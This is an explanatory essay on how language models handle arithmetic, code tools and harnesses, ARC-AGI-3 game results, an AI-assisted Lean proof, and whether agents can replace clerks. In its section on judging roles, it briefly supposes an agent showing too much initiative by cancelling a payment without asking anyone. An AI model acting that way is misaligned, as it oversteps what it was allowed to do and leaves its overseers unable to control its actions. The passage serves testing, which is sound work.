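A network can also contain better information than it outputs. In *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025) trained small classifiers on the internal numbers of Gemma 2 2B while it added three-digit numbers. The classifiers identified the first digit of the correct sum more than 90% of the time, whether or not the model wrote it. Other classifiers predicted with similar accuracy whether the model would make a mistake. The researchers think the network holds a noisy version of the answer and sometimes fails to turn it into the right token. Such classifiers could help developers catch errors, but customers of commercial models usually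 cannot see the models' internal numbers.

### Sums of up to 100 digits

Studies of small sums show how a network adds, but buyers also need to know how often it makes mistakes. Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) measured this in *AI-rithmetic*, a Google study, using a prompt that asked for A + B and told the model to write just the answer. They generated 100 pairs of random numbers for every length from 1 to 100 digits, or 10,000 sums per model. They tested six models on their own, including Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and also tested Gemini 2.5 Pro with the ability to run code. The marking was generous, since a response with several numbers counted as correct if any of them was right.

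Accuracy fell well below 100% for every model without code as the numbers grew, and most already made a noticeable number of mistakes at 20 digits. Most of the mistakes came from lining the numbers up wrongly or from getting a carry wrong in a borderline column:

| Sum | Correct answer | Wrong answer | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 555,555 + 123,456 | 679,011 | 5,679,006 | The first number moved one place to the left |
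| 11 + 19 | 30 | 20 | The ones column makes 10, but the model did not carry |
| 10 + 19 | 29 | 39 | The ones column makes only 9, but the model carried |

Carrying errors and misaligned numbers accounted for 92.4% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's mistakes, 87.9% of Claude Opus 4.1's and 62.9% of GPT-5's. Claude mostly got carries wrong, while the other two mostly misaligned the numbers.

The way models split numbers into tokens explains part of the misalignment. GPT-5 was more accurate when the length of the numbers was a multiple of three, so every token held three digits. Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-4o, which also group digits in threes, most often shifted a number by three places, the length of one token. Gemini and Gemma, which read single digits, most often shifted it by one place. But the models that read single digits misaligned numbers more often overall, so three-digit tokens may help when the length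 is a multiple of three.

Carries are difficult for a language model because it writes the answer from left to right, while a person adding on paper works from right to left. For example, 2,718 + 1,281 is 3,999, but 2,718 + 1,282 is 4,000. Changing the last digit of one number changes the first digit of the answer, so the model has to account for every carry before it writes anything.

*The Shape of Addition* (2026) proposes that the borderline errors arise because the network keeps a running estimate of the carry from the columns to the right, and carries when the estimate reaches 1. For the tens column of 47 + 52, the ones digits add up to 9, so the estimate should be 0.9. If the estimate has noise with a standard deviation of 0.05, it will reach 1 by mistake about 2.3% of the time. An estimate of 0.5 would almost never do so. Errors should therefore cluster in columns that add up to 9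 or 10, which is where Bie and colleagues found them.

Bie and colleagues also tested whether a model's errors on borderline columns, or close carries, are independent of one another. If so, a model that gets each close carry wrong with probability p will answer a sum containing n of them correctly with probability (1 − p)^n. About 20% of columns in a random sum are close carries, so a 100-digit sum has about 20. A model that gets 1% of them wrong would answer that sum correctly with probability 0.99^20, or about 82%. At the same error rate, the chance is about 96% for a 20-digit sum with four close carries and about 13% for a 1,000-digit sum with 200.

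The researchers tested the idea on sums with exactly 15 close carries, counting how many each model got right before its first carry error. The counts were often close to the prediction, especially for Gemma 3 27B. Several models did better than predicted on the last close carry, so errors on close carries are not quite independent. The formula also leaves out misaligned digits, which were GPT-5's main problem. It is most useful as a warning against judging a system on short sums, since a system that adds ten-digit numbers perfectly may still often fail on longer ones.

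### Multiplying with and without written steps

Multiplication takes more work than addition. Multiplying two three-digit numbers takes nine single-digit products, and multiplying two five-digit numbers takes 25. These products then have to be added in the right places. A network that must produce the answer at once has to do all this in a fixed number of layers.

Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026), in *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, report that most models solve more than 90% of three-digit products without written steps, while five-digit products are beyond frontier models. Models differ most at four digits. Given ten solved examples and told to answer immediately, GPT-5.5 got 98.5% of 1,000 four-digit products right, Gemini 3 Flash 96.0%, Claude Opus 4.5 71.8% and GPT-5.2 33.2%. The researchers warn against ranking models by these scores. They could not fully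 stop some models, including both GPT models, from writing out steps, and they discarded the answers that included them, so the remaining problems may be easier. Hosting also affected scores, with Qwen3.5-397B getting 99.3% through an online service and 90.6% on the researchers' own machines.

The number of digits is only a rough guide to difficulty, since 400 × 900 is much easier than 317 × 913. In *Multiplication in Multimodal LLMs*, Balter, Jerzak and Jerzak (2026) measure difficulty by multiplying the total number of digits by the number of non-zero digits. This gives 12 for the first product, 36 for the second and 100 for two five-digit numbers with no zeros. Accuracy fell sharply as this figure rose and was often close to zero above 100. They presented the same problems as text, images and speech. Models read the numbers correctly more than 99% of the time in every form, even when they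 multiplied them wrongly, so misreading caused few of the errors.

Writing out steps helps a model calculate only if each step is small enough. In *Algorithmic Scratchpads and Curriculum Staging for Arithmetic Reasoning in Tiny Transformers* (2026), a network with about 10.6 million parameters learned to split products into parts. For 983 × 43, it had to add 36,000, 2,700, 3,200, 240, 120 and 9. It could produce partial products like these and could add two numbers almost perfectly, but the format required it to add all six parts in a single unwritten step, and it answered 43,992 instead of 42,269. Writing a running total after each addition would have split that step into five additions of two numbers.

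A wrong product can look convincing. Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026), in *Close enough?*, gave 16,991 multiplications to small models. Qwen3.5-2B got only 56.4% right, but its wrong answers were off by an average of 1.1%. For 317 × 913, that is an error of about 3,200, which a person checking whether the answer looked reasonable would probably miss. When the model got the tens digit wrong, its digit still matched the correct one in being odd or even 92.7% of the time, compared with 44.4% expected by chance. This fits the idea that the network tracks whether a number is odd or even separately from its exact digits, but Llama and Gemma models of similar size did not show the pattern. The noise account of carry errors also failed to fit multiplication. A tester should compare every digit with a calculator's answer and give no credit for being close.

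### The strongest models in late 2026

Current models do far better than the ones Google tested when given room to write out their working. In *Sketchpad*, Mohsenvand (2026) compared ten language models on 31 October, using 220 problems. The problems were sums of 10 to 1,000 digits and products of two numbers with 2 to 20 digits each, with 20 problems at each length. The strongest models ran with their reasoning set to high and could write up to 32,768 tokens per problem.

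| Model | Sums of 10 to 100 digits (60) | 300-digit sums (20) | 1,000-digit sums (20) | Products (120) | Total (220) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 60 | 18 | 19 | 120 | 217 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 60 | 19 | 17 | 120 | 216 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 60 | 18 | 9 | 120 | 207 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 59 | 18 | 2 | 120 | 199 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 50 | 0 | 0 | 99 | 149 |

The three leading models got everything right at the sizes that occur in ordinary work, and few people ever need to add 300-digit numbers. Each model had only one attempt per problem, so the gap between 217 and 216 is not meaningful.

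How the models failed matters more to a user. Nine of Gemini's 13 errors came from running out of tokens, which at least shows that something went wrong. GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 finished all their wrong answers well within the token limit and presented them in the same form as the right ones. Some of these answers differed from the correct sum in a single digit, and one differed in 637.

### Why a perfect score is not a guarantee

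The three leading models got all 120 products right, but that does not show that they always multiply correctly. A model that gets 2.5% of such products wrong would still have about a 5% chance of a perfect score. A larger test would lower that chance, but not to zero, and it would cover only numbers of the lengths tested.

Mohsenvand proved that if a model writes out its steps and each step can depend on all the earlier ones, no finite set of tests can establish that the model is exact at every length. The proof uses a network with a slight disturbance that grows as the working gets longer. For any finite set of tests, the disturbance can be set so that it causes no error up to the length of the longest test but does cause one beyond it. Real models may not behave like this, but passing tests cannot rule it out.

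Sketchpad gets round the problem by limiting what the model can see. Mohsenvand trained Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small model, to do arithmetic on a grid of cells much like squared paper. Ordinary software shows the model three cells at a time, and the model has no access to its previous steps. To add 47 and 53, it proceeds as follows:

1. The software shows a blank carry cell, a 7 and a 3. The model outputs 10, so the software writes 0 and puts a 1 in the next carry cell.
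2. The software shows 1, 4 and 5. The model outputs 10 again, and the software writes another 0 and carries 1.
3. The software shows 1 and two blanks. The model outputs 1, which completes 100.
4. The software shows three blanks, and the model outputs a signal to stop.

The carry cell can be blank or 1, and each of the other two cells can be blank or any of ten digits, so addition has only 2 × 11 × 11 = 242 possible views. A 1,000-digit sum takes more steps than 47 + 53 but uses the same 242 views. If the model gives the right output for all 242, every step of any sum must be right, and so must the answer. Multiplication adds 1,553 views, and subtraction and division add 651, making 2,446 in total. The trained model gave the right output for all of them and then solved all 220 problems, while the same model without this setup had solved 23.

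The check must also allow for rounding in the hardware. At each step the network scores every possible output and chooses the one with the highest score. On the laptop Mohsenvand used, the correct output led by at least 3.02 points in every view, so a disturbance that moves each score by less than 1.51 cannot change the choice. Storing the model's parameters less precisely can cause bigger shifts. In an earlier version, it turned a lead of 9.4 into a deficit of 8.9. The guarantee therefore applies only to the machine that ran the check, and a user with different hardware has to repeat the check, which took 3.5 minutes.

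The guarantee does not cover the software that lays out the grid, or whatever turns a question into a sum. A conversational version of the model set up the wrong calculation for about 7% of word problems and scored 5.8 points lower than the original model on new school-level problems. Sketchpad shows that a neural network can be as exact as a calculator when each of its steps is as narrow as a calculator's.

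### Handing the sum to a program

For most purposes, a model that can run code has an easier way to get exact answers. It can write one line of Python code and let the computer do the arithmetic. Python handles whole numbers of any practical length, so this avoids the misaligned columns and missed carries. In Google's tests, Gemini 2.5 Pro with code execution was the only system whose accuracy did not drop significantly as the numbers got longer.

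The language model still made mistakes because it sometimes ran no code and sometimes copied the program's answer incorrectly. A better calculator would not prevent these errors, since both happen in the language model. A model can also run the wrong calculation, which is a failure of reasoning rather than arithmetic.

Mohsenvand measured the first error in a small model. Prompted with four examples, Qwen3.5-0.8B called the exact procedure for only 81% of the problems that needed it. After training on when to call the procedure, it did so for 98.9% of them, and only 0.6% of its calls were unnecessary. Larger models probably start from a higher rate, but testers should still measure it, because a model that skips the calculator may return a number that looks calculated.

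To test whether a system uses a calculator without being prompted, a tester can include arithmetic in a request about something else, since asking it to multiply two huge numbers suggests that a calculator is needed. For example, the tester could ask for a polite reply to a customer that states the total of 14 items on an invoice, with discounts and tax. The tester can then check the system's log to see whether it ran a program and, if it did, compare the total in the log with the total in the reply. If the two differ, the model copied the answer wrongly. Repeating the request with different prices shows how often each error occurs.

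As with stored records, software can insert the result into the document so that the model doesn't have to retype it. Developers can also have the program read the prices from the original file, because a model that retypes them may enter a wrong figure, and the program would then calculate correctly from the wrong number. To prevent the first error, the harness can require a program for certain kinds of work, such as payroll or drug doses, instead of letting the model choose.

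### The speed and cost of one multiplication

The popular description also includes speed. A processor multiplies 123,456 by 654,321 in about a nanosecond and gets 80,779,853,376. Sketchpad takes about 6.5 seconds on a laptop, more than six billion times as long, according to a formula that Mohsenvand found to match measured times closely. Its small network performs about a trillion arithmetic operations in that time, using the common estimate of two operations per parameter for each token.

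A large model that writes out its working uses more computation still. If it writes 500 tokens for this product and the provider charges $10 per million tokens, the answer costs half a cent. A million such products would cost $5,000, while a processor would compute them all in about a millisecond.

Giving the model a program does not make a single multiplication fast, because the model still has to write the instruction, wait for the program to start and read the result, which usually takes a second or more. The advantage comes from doing many calculations at once. One short program can process a million spreadsheet rows with roughly as many tokens as a single multiplication takes, but a model that calls the calculator separately for each row has to write a million instructions and could make a copying error in any of them. A speed test should therefore use a file with thousands of rows and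 check the log to confirm that one program processed the whole file.

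## Testing reasoning, memory and computation together

A program can process a million spreadsheet rows exactly, but something has to decide which program to write and what to do with its output. An agent does this in a loop. Suppose a wholesaler asks one to find which of last year's 40,000 orders had the wrong delivery charge:

1. The harness puts the request into the context window, with a list of the available tools and any notes from earlier work.
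2. The model plans. It needs the price list for deliveries, so it writes a query to find it.
3. Ordinary software runs the query, and the harness adds the price list to the context window.
4. The model writes a program that recalculates every charge. The processor runs it on all 40,000 orders and prints the number of mismatches and a few examples.
5. The model reads the printout. If 9,000 orders don't match, it may suspect that prices changed during the year, so it looks for an older price list and corrects the program.
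6. The model saves a note that prices changed on 1 July. The note sits in a file, so it survives if the context window fills up.

The lookup and the arithmetic are as exact as on any computer. The model's reasoning determines what to look up, whether 9,000 mismatches are plausible, and when to stop. If the agent doesn't check whether there is a second price list, it will calculate thousands of differences exactly and wrongly report them as errors.

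The survey *Code as Agent Harness* (2026) separates the model's own abilities from the infrastructure the harness provides and the code the agent writes as it works. A score on a task like this one depends on all three. Testers can see how much the harness contributes by running the same model in different harnesses, as ARC Prize did with ARC-AGI-3.

### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 consists of 135 games. Unlike the earlier ARC puzzles, they give no worked examples. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours, and can press a few keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nobody tells the player what the keys do or how to win. In one game, g50t, rewinding creates a "ghost" that repeats the player's previous path, so the player has to plan a route on which the ghost will hold a switch open.

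Each game has at least six levels. The first is easy, and later levels combine rules the player has already met. Nothing changes between moves, so quick reflexes don't help. According to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the designers left out letters, numbers and conventions such as green for "go". They also had a program play at random for a million steps to check that luck alone would not get a player past any level after the first.

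The score depends on how many moves a player needs compared with a human baseline:

level score = (baseline moves ÷ player's moves)², up to a maximum of 115%

If the baseline is 10 moves, a system that takes 20 scores 25% and one that takes 100 scores 1%. An unfinished level scores zero. Each level is weighted by its number, so level 2 counts twice as much as level 1 and level 6 counts six times as much. A player who matches the baseline on the first three levels of a six-level game and then gets stuck scores (1 + 2 + 3) ÷ 21, or about 29%.

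Only moves made in the game count toward a system's score, so it can reason for an hour or simulate a million possible routes before pressing a key without affecting the result. The test measures how much experience of the game a system needs, but is a poor measure of how much computing it uses.

### What "humans score 100%" means

When ARC Prize (2026) launched the test in March, it announced that humans score 100% and the best AI 0.26%. To measure human performance, it had brought more than 450 members of the public to a test centre in San Francisco for 90-minute sessions. It paid them $115 to $140, plus $5 for each game they completed. About ten people tried each game, with one attempt each, and a game qualified for the test if at least two of them finished every level.

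ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* gives the results for the 25 public games. These are some of them:

| Game | People who tried it | People who finished it |
|---|---|---|
| r11l | 10 | 10 |
| tu93 | 13 | 9 |
| tr87 | 12 | 6 |
| g50t | 14 | 3 |
| bp35 | 14 | 2 |
| All 25 public games | 342 | 145 (42%) |

As with ARC-AGI-2, the 100% means only that somebody solved each game, and most attempts failed. The baseline is the median number of moves among the people who completed the level, so it also excludes the failures. If three people out of ten complete a level, the middle one sets the baseline and scores 100%. The fastest can score at most 115%, the slowest at most 100%, and the other seven score zero, so the average for all ten cannot exceed 31.5%.

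A forum user, momom2, called the launch claim "basically p-hacking", meaning that ARC Prize had chosen a measure that guaranteed the result it wanted. That is a fair complaint about the claim, but the baseline is a reasonable standard for skilled play, as long as nobody mistakes it for an average person's score. A system that scored 40% might have played about as well as an average person.

### How the early models failed

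The best models in March 2026 scored far below people. Under the original scoring, which used the second-best person as the baseline, The Decoder reported a top score of 0.37%, for Gemini 3.1 Pro. After ARC Prize changed the baseline to the median person, Claude Opus 4.6 led with 0.50%.

The next models, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7, did no better, scoring 0.43% and 0.18%. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examined 160 of their recordings and reasoning traces. The most common problem was that a model identified what a key did but not what it was for. In the game cd82, the player has to turn a container and then dip it in paint to copy a target pattern. Opus 4.7 had identified the key that turned the container by its fourth step and the key that applied paint by its sixth, but it never combined the two.

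The models also mistook games for familiar ones. GPT-5.5 treated ls20, a game about matching keys, as the arcade game Breakout. Even finishing a level could mislead them. Opus 4.7 finished the first level of ka59 in 37 moves while acting on the mistaken theory that a click teleported its character. That level was forgiving enough for this to work, but the next one was not, and the model kept its theory and never recovered.

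Some of these reasoning failures are also failures of memory. A player who cannot look back 200 moves has trouble noticing that a theory is wrong. Each board has 4,096 cells, so a few hundred boards quickly use up a context window, and summaries lose detail.

The harness in *PRO-LONG* (Fox, Wang and colleagues, 2026) writes each move to a log file, along with the agent's plan, the score and the complete resulting board. The agent searches the log with code, for example to find every move that changed the score, so it never has to read the whole log.

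The log also lets an agent check its theory of a game against the recorded moves. In one game, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 wrote a small simulator of the rules it had inferred, then a script that replayed its logged moves through the simulator and compared each predicted board with the recorded one. Where they differed, it revised the rule. Another harness, Schema, adds a search once the simulator's predictions match the record. It tries each move alone, then every pair of moves, and so on until it finds a sequence that wins. With four directions to choose from, there are 1,048,576 possible ten-move sequences, too many for a person to try but few enough for a computer to check quickly.

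On the public games, adding the log to coding agents raised their scores by an average of 18 points. GPT-5.5 reached 41.2% and Opus 4.6 42.4%. The public games are easier than the private ones, so these results are not directly comparable with the scores below 1%. Fox and colleagues also found that extra features, such as a tool for writing notes, added little once the agent had the full log. This fits the results of recall tests, since the log is an ordinary file and the model's notes are summaries.

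Memory alone was not enough for every game. In early tests by ARC Prize, a harness from the same Duke University team raised Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a version of tr87, but the model scored 0% on bp35 with or without it.

### GPT-6 Astra under two conditions

In July 2026, ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reported that the model scored 30.2%, the highest score until then. GPT-6 Astra followed in September, and ARC Prize ran it in two harnesses on the 55 "semi-private" games, which it keeps for testing commercial models.

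The standard harness carries only the model's visible reply from one move to the next. Astra could write notes in that reply, but its hidden reasoning was gone by the following move, so it resembled a player who forgets everything between turns except what is on a notepad. The second harness, the Provider Adapter, uses OpenAI's own features to preserve the hidden reasoning, and it shortens the conversation when it gets long. These are results from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*:

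| Reasoning effort | Score, own notes only | Score, reasoning preserved | Cost, own notes only | Cost, reasoning preserved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,098 | $17,332 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,705 | $18,817 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,166 | $21,298 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,791 | $23,457 |

The 99.9% is the best of six runs with preserved reasoning, the lowest of which scored 96.7%. The harness mattered far more than the effort setting. With reasoning preserved, Astra scored higher at the lowest setting than it did at the highest with only its notes. The runs were also cheaper, probably because the model did not have to work the game out again at every move. On the games Astra solved in both harnesses, preserving the reasoning cut token use by 49%.

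Astra had only its notes to rely on, so it invented a shorthand. One single-line note recorded the turn number, Astra's position, that it was facing west and that it was carrying nothing. Others listed the remaining moves in order.

In the run with maximum effort and preserved reasoning, which scored 98.6%, Astra used fewer moves than the median successful person on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize found that once a leading model works out a game's rules, it usually plays about as efficiently as people do. The organization had expected people to remain more efficient even after AI could finish the games.

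Astra's best run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $340 a game. ARC Prize puts the cost of its human testers at $12.78 per attempted game, before bonuses. If 42% of attempts succeed, as on the public games, a completed game costs about $35, including the $5 bonus. The private games are harder, so the true human figure is probably higher, but Astra still seems to have cost several times as much as a person.

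ARC Prize also ran Astra in PRO-LONG, where it could run code in a sandbox. For the maze game tu93, Astra first wrote a program to find routes, then one for combat and another to predict patrol movements, along with a script that checked its predictions against the actual board. ARC Prize warns that its human testers could not run code and had no scratch pad. The result therefore measures the model and its tools together, and the comparison with people is uneven.

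### Which score to use

Many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* pointed out that Sol's score came from the standard harness, so the fair comparison is with Astra's 62.7% on that harness. That is still about an eightfold increase in two months.

ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games in the standard harness, which is also better for comparing companies' models on equal terms. But it is a strange way to test a mind, since the human testers did not have to forget their reasoning after every move. According to TNW, the adapter uses documented features that any developer can call, so the 99.9% score is probably the better guide to what a customer could get from Astra on games like these. ARC Prize now reports both scores.

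Other models soon caught up, and ARC-AGI-3 is now saturated for the best models. As of November 2026, ARC Prize lists Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09%, Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72% and GPT-6.2 at 100%. It lists the original GPT-6 at 99.95%, far above Astra's scores in the standard harness, so the list evidently includes results with reasoning preserved. Cheaper models remain far behind. Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small scored 81.7% on the puzzles of ARC-AGI-2 but only 2.55% on the games of ARC-AGI-3.

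Even so, ARC Prize does not call Astra AGI, and Mike Knoop, one of its founders, wrote that the evidence for doing so was still lacking. When ARC Prize launched the test, it said that saturating it would not prove AGI, which it defines as the ability to acquire any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person. The games have fixed rules and definite endings, and a given move in a given situation always has the same effect. In a job, customers change their minds and it may be unclear when the work is finished.

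### Do people and models learn the games in the same way?

A system could match people's results without learning as they do. In *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds*, Liu, Warrier and colleagues (2026) asked 64 people to think aloud while playing the public games, and compared 144 successful attempts with the published records of AI agents.

People and successful agents were clearly similar in two ways. About a quarter of the people and a fifth of the successful agents compared a game to something familiar, as when one player took an object for a teleport pipe from the Mario games. Both groups also abandoned most of their wrong conclusions about the rules, 11 of 15 for people and 451 of 593 for successful agents.

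The successful agents described rules more precisely than people did. Half of the human records contained a rough description of a rule, such as an enemy that "follows" the player, with no mention of how far behind it stays. Only 14.3% of the successful agents' records did. One agent described a patrolling enemy by the five rows it visits and noted that its round trip took eight moves. People were also more likely to try things without a theory in mind.

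Part of this gap may come from comparing speech with written notes, since few people would say a list of coordinates out loud. But the agents' style suits a system that can pass its description of the game to a program, which needs the exact distance the enemy keeps. The combined system seems to reason in a way that suits its use of a computer, and a tester who wants specifically human-like reasoning would have to test for it separately.

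### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which Levent Alpöge of Anthropic released on 20 November 2026, shows the same combination at the limit of human knowledge. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns the zeta function, a formula closely connected to the spacing of the prime numbers. The function equals zero at the negative even numbers and at infinitely many other points, all of which lie on a single line according to the hypothesis.

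Calculation alone could not settle this. Computers had already checked trillions of the points and found every one on the line, but there are always more to check, so a proof needs an argument that covers all of them at once.

Alpöge, a specialist in the field, guided the approach, but said that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line" (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). The proof is 17 million lines of code for the proof checker Lean. Reading it at one line a second, day and night, would take more than six months.

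Lean checked the proof's steps but did not find them. According to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Lean's community certified the proof the day after its release, following several independent checks. The mathematician Michael Rubinstein also confirmed it, along with a 76,000-line version that appeared five days later.

People still had to confirm that the statement Lean checked was the Riemann hypothesis, because a proof checker will accept a correct proof of the wrong theorem. This is far less work than checking the proof, since the statement is only a few lines long.

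The proof is therefore evidence of what a specialist, a model and exact software can do together. It does not show what Claude would have done without Alpöge. But specialists had worked on the problem for more than a century, and had used computers for the last few decades, so it is hard to argue that the model's part was minor.

### An older argument for the combination

Long before any of these systems existed, two writers argued that a machine that only equalled people at reasoning would already be ahead of them overall. Sotala (2012), in *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds*, surveyed what a mind running on a computer might gain from its hardware, from changing its own design and from cooperating with copies of itself. Nick Bostrom listed ten such advantages in *Superintelligence* (2014), reprinted in AI Impacts' *Sources of advantage for digital agents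 over biological agents*. Recent results allow a rough test of several of them.

Bostrom compares the speed of neurons, which fire at most about 200 times a second, with that of processors, which run at two billion cycles a second. Sotala adds that a mind only 10% faster than its rivals would gain more than a month every year. But a language model multiplies numbers far more slowly than the chip it runs on, so it does not think as fast as the chip computes. Speed also depends on how the system is organised, since Astra ran about 3.7 times faster when the harness preserved its reasoning.

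Bostrom notes that people have a small working memory and cites an estimate that a brain stores only about a billion bits, or 125 megabytes. Astra could work with whole boards and long plans, but it lost more than a third of its score when the harness discarded its reasoning. The computer's memory helped only when developers connected it to the model.

**Copying.** Raising a child in the United States cost more than $200,000 when Sotala wrote, and the child then needed years of training before doing skilled work. Software can be running on a second machine within minutes. The copies still cost money to run, and they help only if the work can be divided. Sotala cites Amdahl's law, a formula for the gain from adding processors:

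speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − f) + f ÷ n)

Here f is the share of the work that can be divided and n is the number of processors, here copies. If 90% of a project can be divided, 1,000 copies finish it only about 9.9 times as fast as one. Astra can play 55 games at once on 55 copies, but those copies cannot play one game 55 times as fast, because each move depends on the last. Copies also share weaknesses, so if one mistakes a game for Breakout, the others may well do the same.

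Bostrom imagined a billion copies of a program pooling their memories every hour, so that each would know what all the others had learned. Today's agents can do something much weaker by sharing files. Fox and colleagues had an agent play the dungeon game NetHack five times on the same map, keeping its log between attempts. It scored up to 2.2 times as much as an agent without the log. The log gave the agent better records to consult but did not change its parameters.

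Sotala expected digital minds to design mental modules for particular tasks, and thought this might be enough for them to outperform people even on ordinary hardware. Astra's maze, combat and patrol programs are a modest version of this.

On ARC-AGI-3 the argument held up well. The best score went from below 1% in March to better than the median successful player in September, so AI spent hardly any time at a human level. The argument held up less well for office workflows, where Astra scored only 41.4%. A system can reason at a human level on some kinds of problems but not others, and the argument applies only to those where it does.

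### Doesn't a person with a computer already have this?

An accountant with a spreadsheet has human reasoning, exact records and fast arithmetic, so the combination in the popular description has existed for decades. This objection is right about what the combination can do in principle. It also identifies a flaw in many comparisons, which set an AI agent with a computer against a person without one, a choice an employer would not face. A fair version of ARC-AGI-3 would give the human testers a laptop and let them write programs.

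Most of them probably would not use it, and that is where the combinations differ. Writing a simulator might take a skilled programmer an afternoon, which is too long for a game that lasts 20 minutes. An agent can write one in minutes, so it is worth writing even for a single level. Similarly, a person could have used a program to check all of the wholesaler's 40,000 orders at any time, but might never have thought the saving was worth a day's work.

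A company can also run many copies of an agent, which it can't do with its best accountant. But the accountant remembers last year's audit, improves with practice and knows when a strange order is normal for a particular customer. The useful comparison is between an agent with its tools and a trained person with the usual tools, on the same task and deadline. It should also include the cost of checking each one's work.

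Another combination is a person working with an AI agent, which was the combination that succeeded on the Riemann hypothesis. If adding the person still improves the result, the system does not yet replace everything the person contributes.

### Many specialists instead of one general model

In *An Alternative Trajectory for Generative AI*, Belova, Kansal and colleagues (2026) propose getting breadth by combining narrow systems. Each would be a small language model with deep knowledge of one field, trained on carefully chosen texts and on structured sources such as knowledge graphs, which record facts as links between things. A small general model would route requests. If asked to evaluate a new drug, it would send the legal and biochemical parts to the models specializing in those fields, which would then reconcile their findings.

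Belova and colleagues expect a team of specialist models to use far less energy than one giant model, because only the relevant specialists run. An organisation could also replace one specialist without retraining the rest. They argue that if such a team outperformed large general models in every field, nobody would need a single model that does everything. This seems plausible for work that falls into known categories. Deep Blue and AlphaFold showed how good a narrow system can be, and a company that processes the same kinds of document every day has little need for a model that can also play games.

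Dividing work among agents does not always produce an obvious gain, however. A harness called Arcgentica used a similar structure for ARC-AGI-3. Its coordinator never interacted with the game, while four assistants explored, formed theories, tested them, solved levels and sent summaries to the coordinator. With Opus 4.6, Arcgentica scored 39.0% on the public games, while the single agent with a complete log scored 42.4%. The difference is small, and the four assistants were the same model in different roles rather than trained specialists.

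A tester can give a team of specialists problems that combine their fields. Whether a drug is legal may depend on how its chemistry is classified, so neither the lawyer nor the chemist can finish without the other's answer. The tester should also include a task that none of the specialists covers. ARC-AGI-3's designers tried to make every game unlike existing ones, so the router has no ready-made expert to call. Astra handled the game tu93 by writing the specialised programs it needed. A router that could do the same for any unfamiliar task would itself be a general model.

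## Judging whether a system can take over a job

A system could do every task in a clerk's job description and the business might still need a clerk. The agent that checked the wholesaler's 40,000 delivery charges did one task. The clerk who normally looks after those charges also takes calls from annoyed customers, remembers that one hotel pays a lower rate because of an old dispute, notices that a driver keeps entering the wrong depot, and has to answer to the owner when a wrong bill goes out.

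In 2005 Nils Nilsson proposed the employment test, which would measure progress towards human-level AI by the fraction of human jobs that machines could do acceptably. He preferred systems that could learn a job from a teacher, as a trainee does, to a special-purpose program for each job. OpenAI's work-based definition could be applied by counting either jobs or tasks. If AI did 80% of the tasks in every office job, someone counting tasks would report 80%, but someone counting jobs might report zero.

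Running Nilsson's test in full would require placing a system in thousands of workplaces for months. Researchers instead test AI systems on samples of work, and tend to choose the parts of jobs that are easiest to write down and grade.

### What a role needs beyond skill at its tasks

In a real workplace, tasks connect to other tasks and often involve other people. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, adds that it may be unclear what needs doing, that goals change during a project, and that colleagues can disagree afterwards about whether someone did the work well. An employee handles this for days between conversations with a manager. If an agent can't, the manager ends up doing part of its job.

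OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in October 2026, agents working independently inside the company completed an estimated 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35% of those that would take four to eight hours, up from 23% and 13% in March. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, but only 25% of the time at writing code for the software that runs finished models. The agents are improving quickly, but few managers would let an employee do a day's work unsupervised if about two out of three such assignments failed.

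Employees also get better at a particular job. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that measures what AI agents can do, hires skilled professionals to take its tests. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a METR paper, compares these professionals to new hires or freelancers because they know nothing about the project beforehand. A clerk is no longer a new hire after a few months, but an agent that works from saved notes and does not improve with practice still works like a well-briefed new hire.

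To check whether a system reports problems it wasn't asked to look for, testers can plant one near the task, such as a supplier's duplicate invoice in a folder that the system has to open for another reason. A system that never mentions the duplicate has still done its task, but most employers would expect a person to point it out. A system can also show too much initiative, for example by cancelling a payment without asking anyone.

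Dealing with people is harder to test, because the clerk may have to persuade the driver to change a habit, or judge whether a customer who threatens to leave means it. Someone also has to answer for mistakes. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger its chatbot had misinformed about bereavement fares, and rejected the idea that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. Software cannot pay damages or lose a professional licence. The person who answers for it will want to check its work, which takes time that a test of the software alone does not measure.

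### The capabilities missing in 2020

Berruti and colleagues, writing for the consultancy McKinsey, listed seven capabilities that AI still lacked in April 2020. Two of them, fine motor skills and navigation, concern physical work. AI has progressed at very different rates on the other five.

Natural language understanding has improved the most clearly. In 2020, people worried that software could not follow context across several sentences and lacked the common sense that writers expect of readers. In 2025, Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-5 full marks for reading and writing. Reasoning over professional documents is still difficult, though. When Artificial Analysis tested this, GPT-6 Astra met every marking criterion on 31% of attempts.

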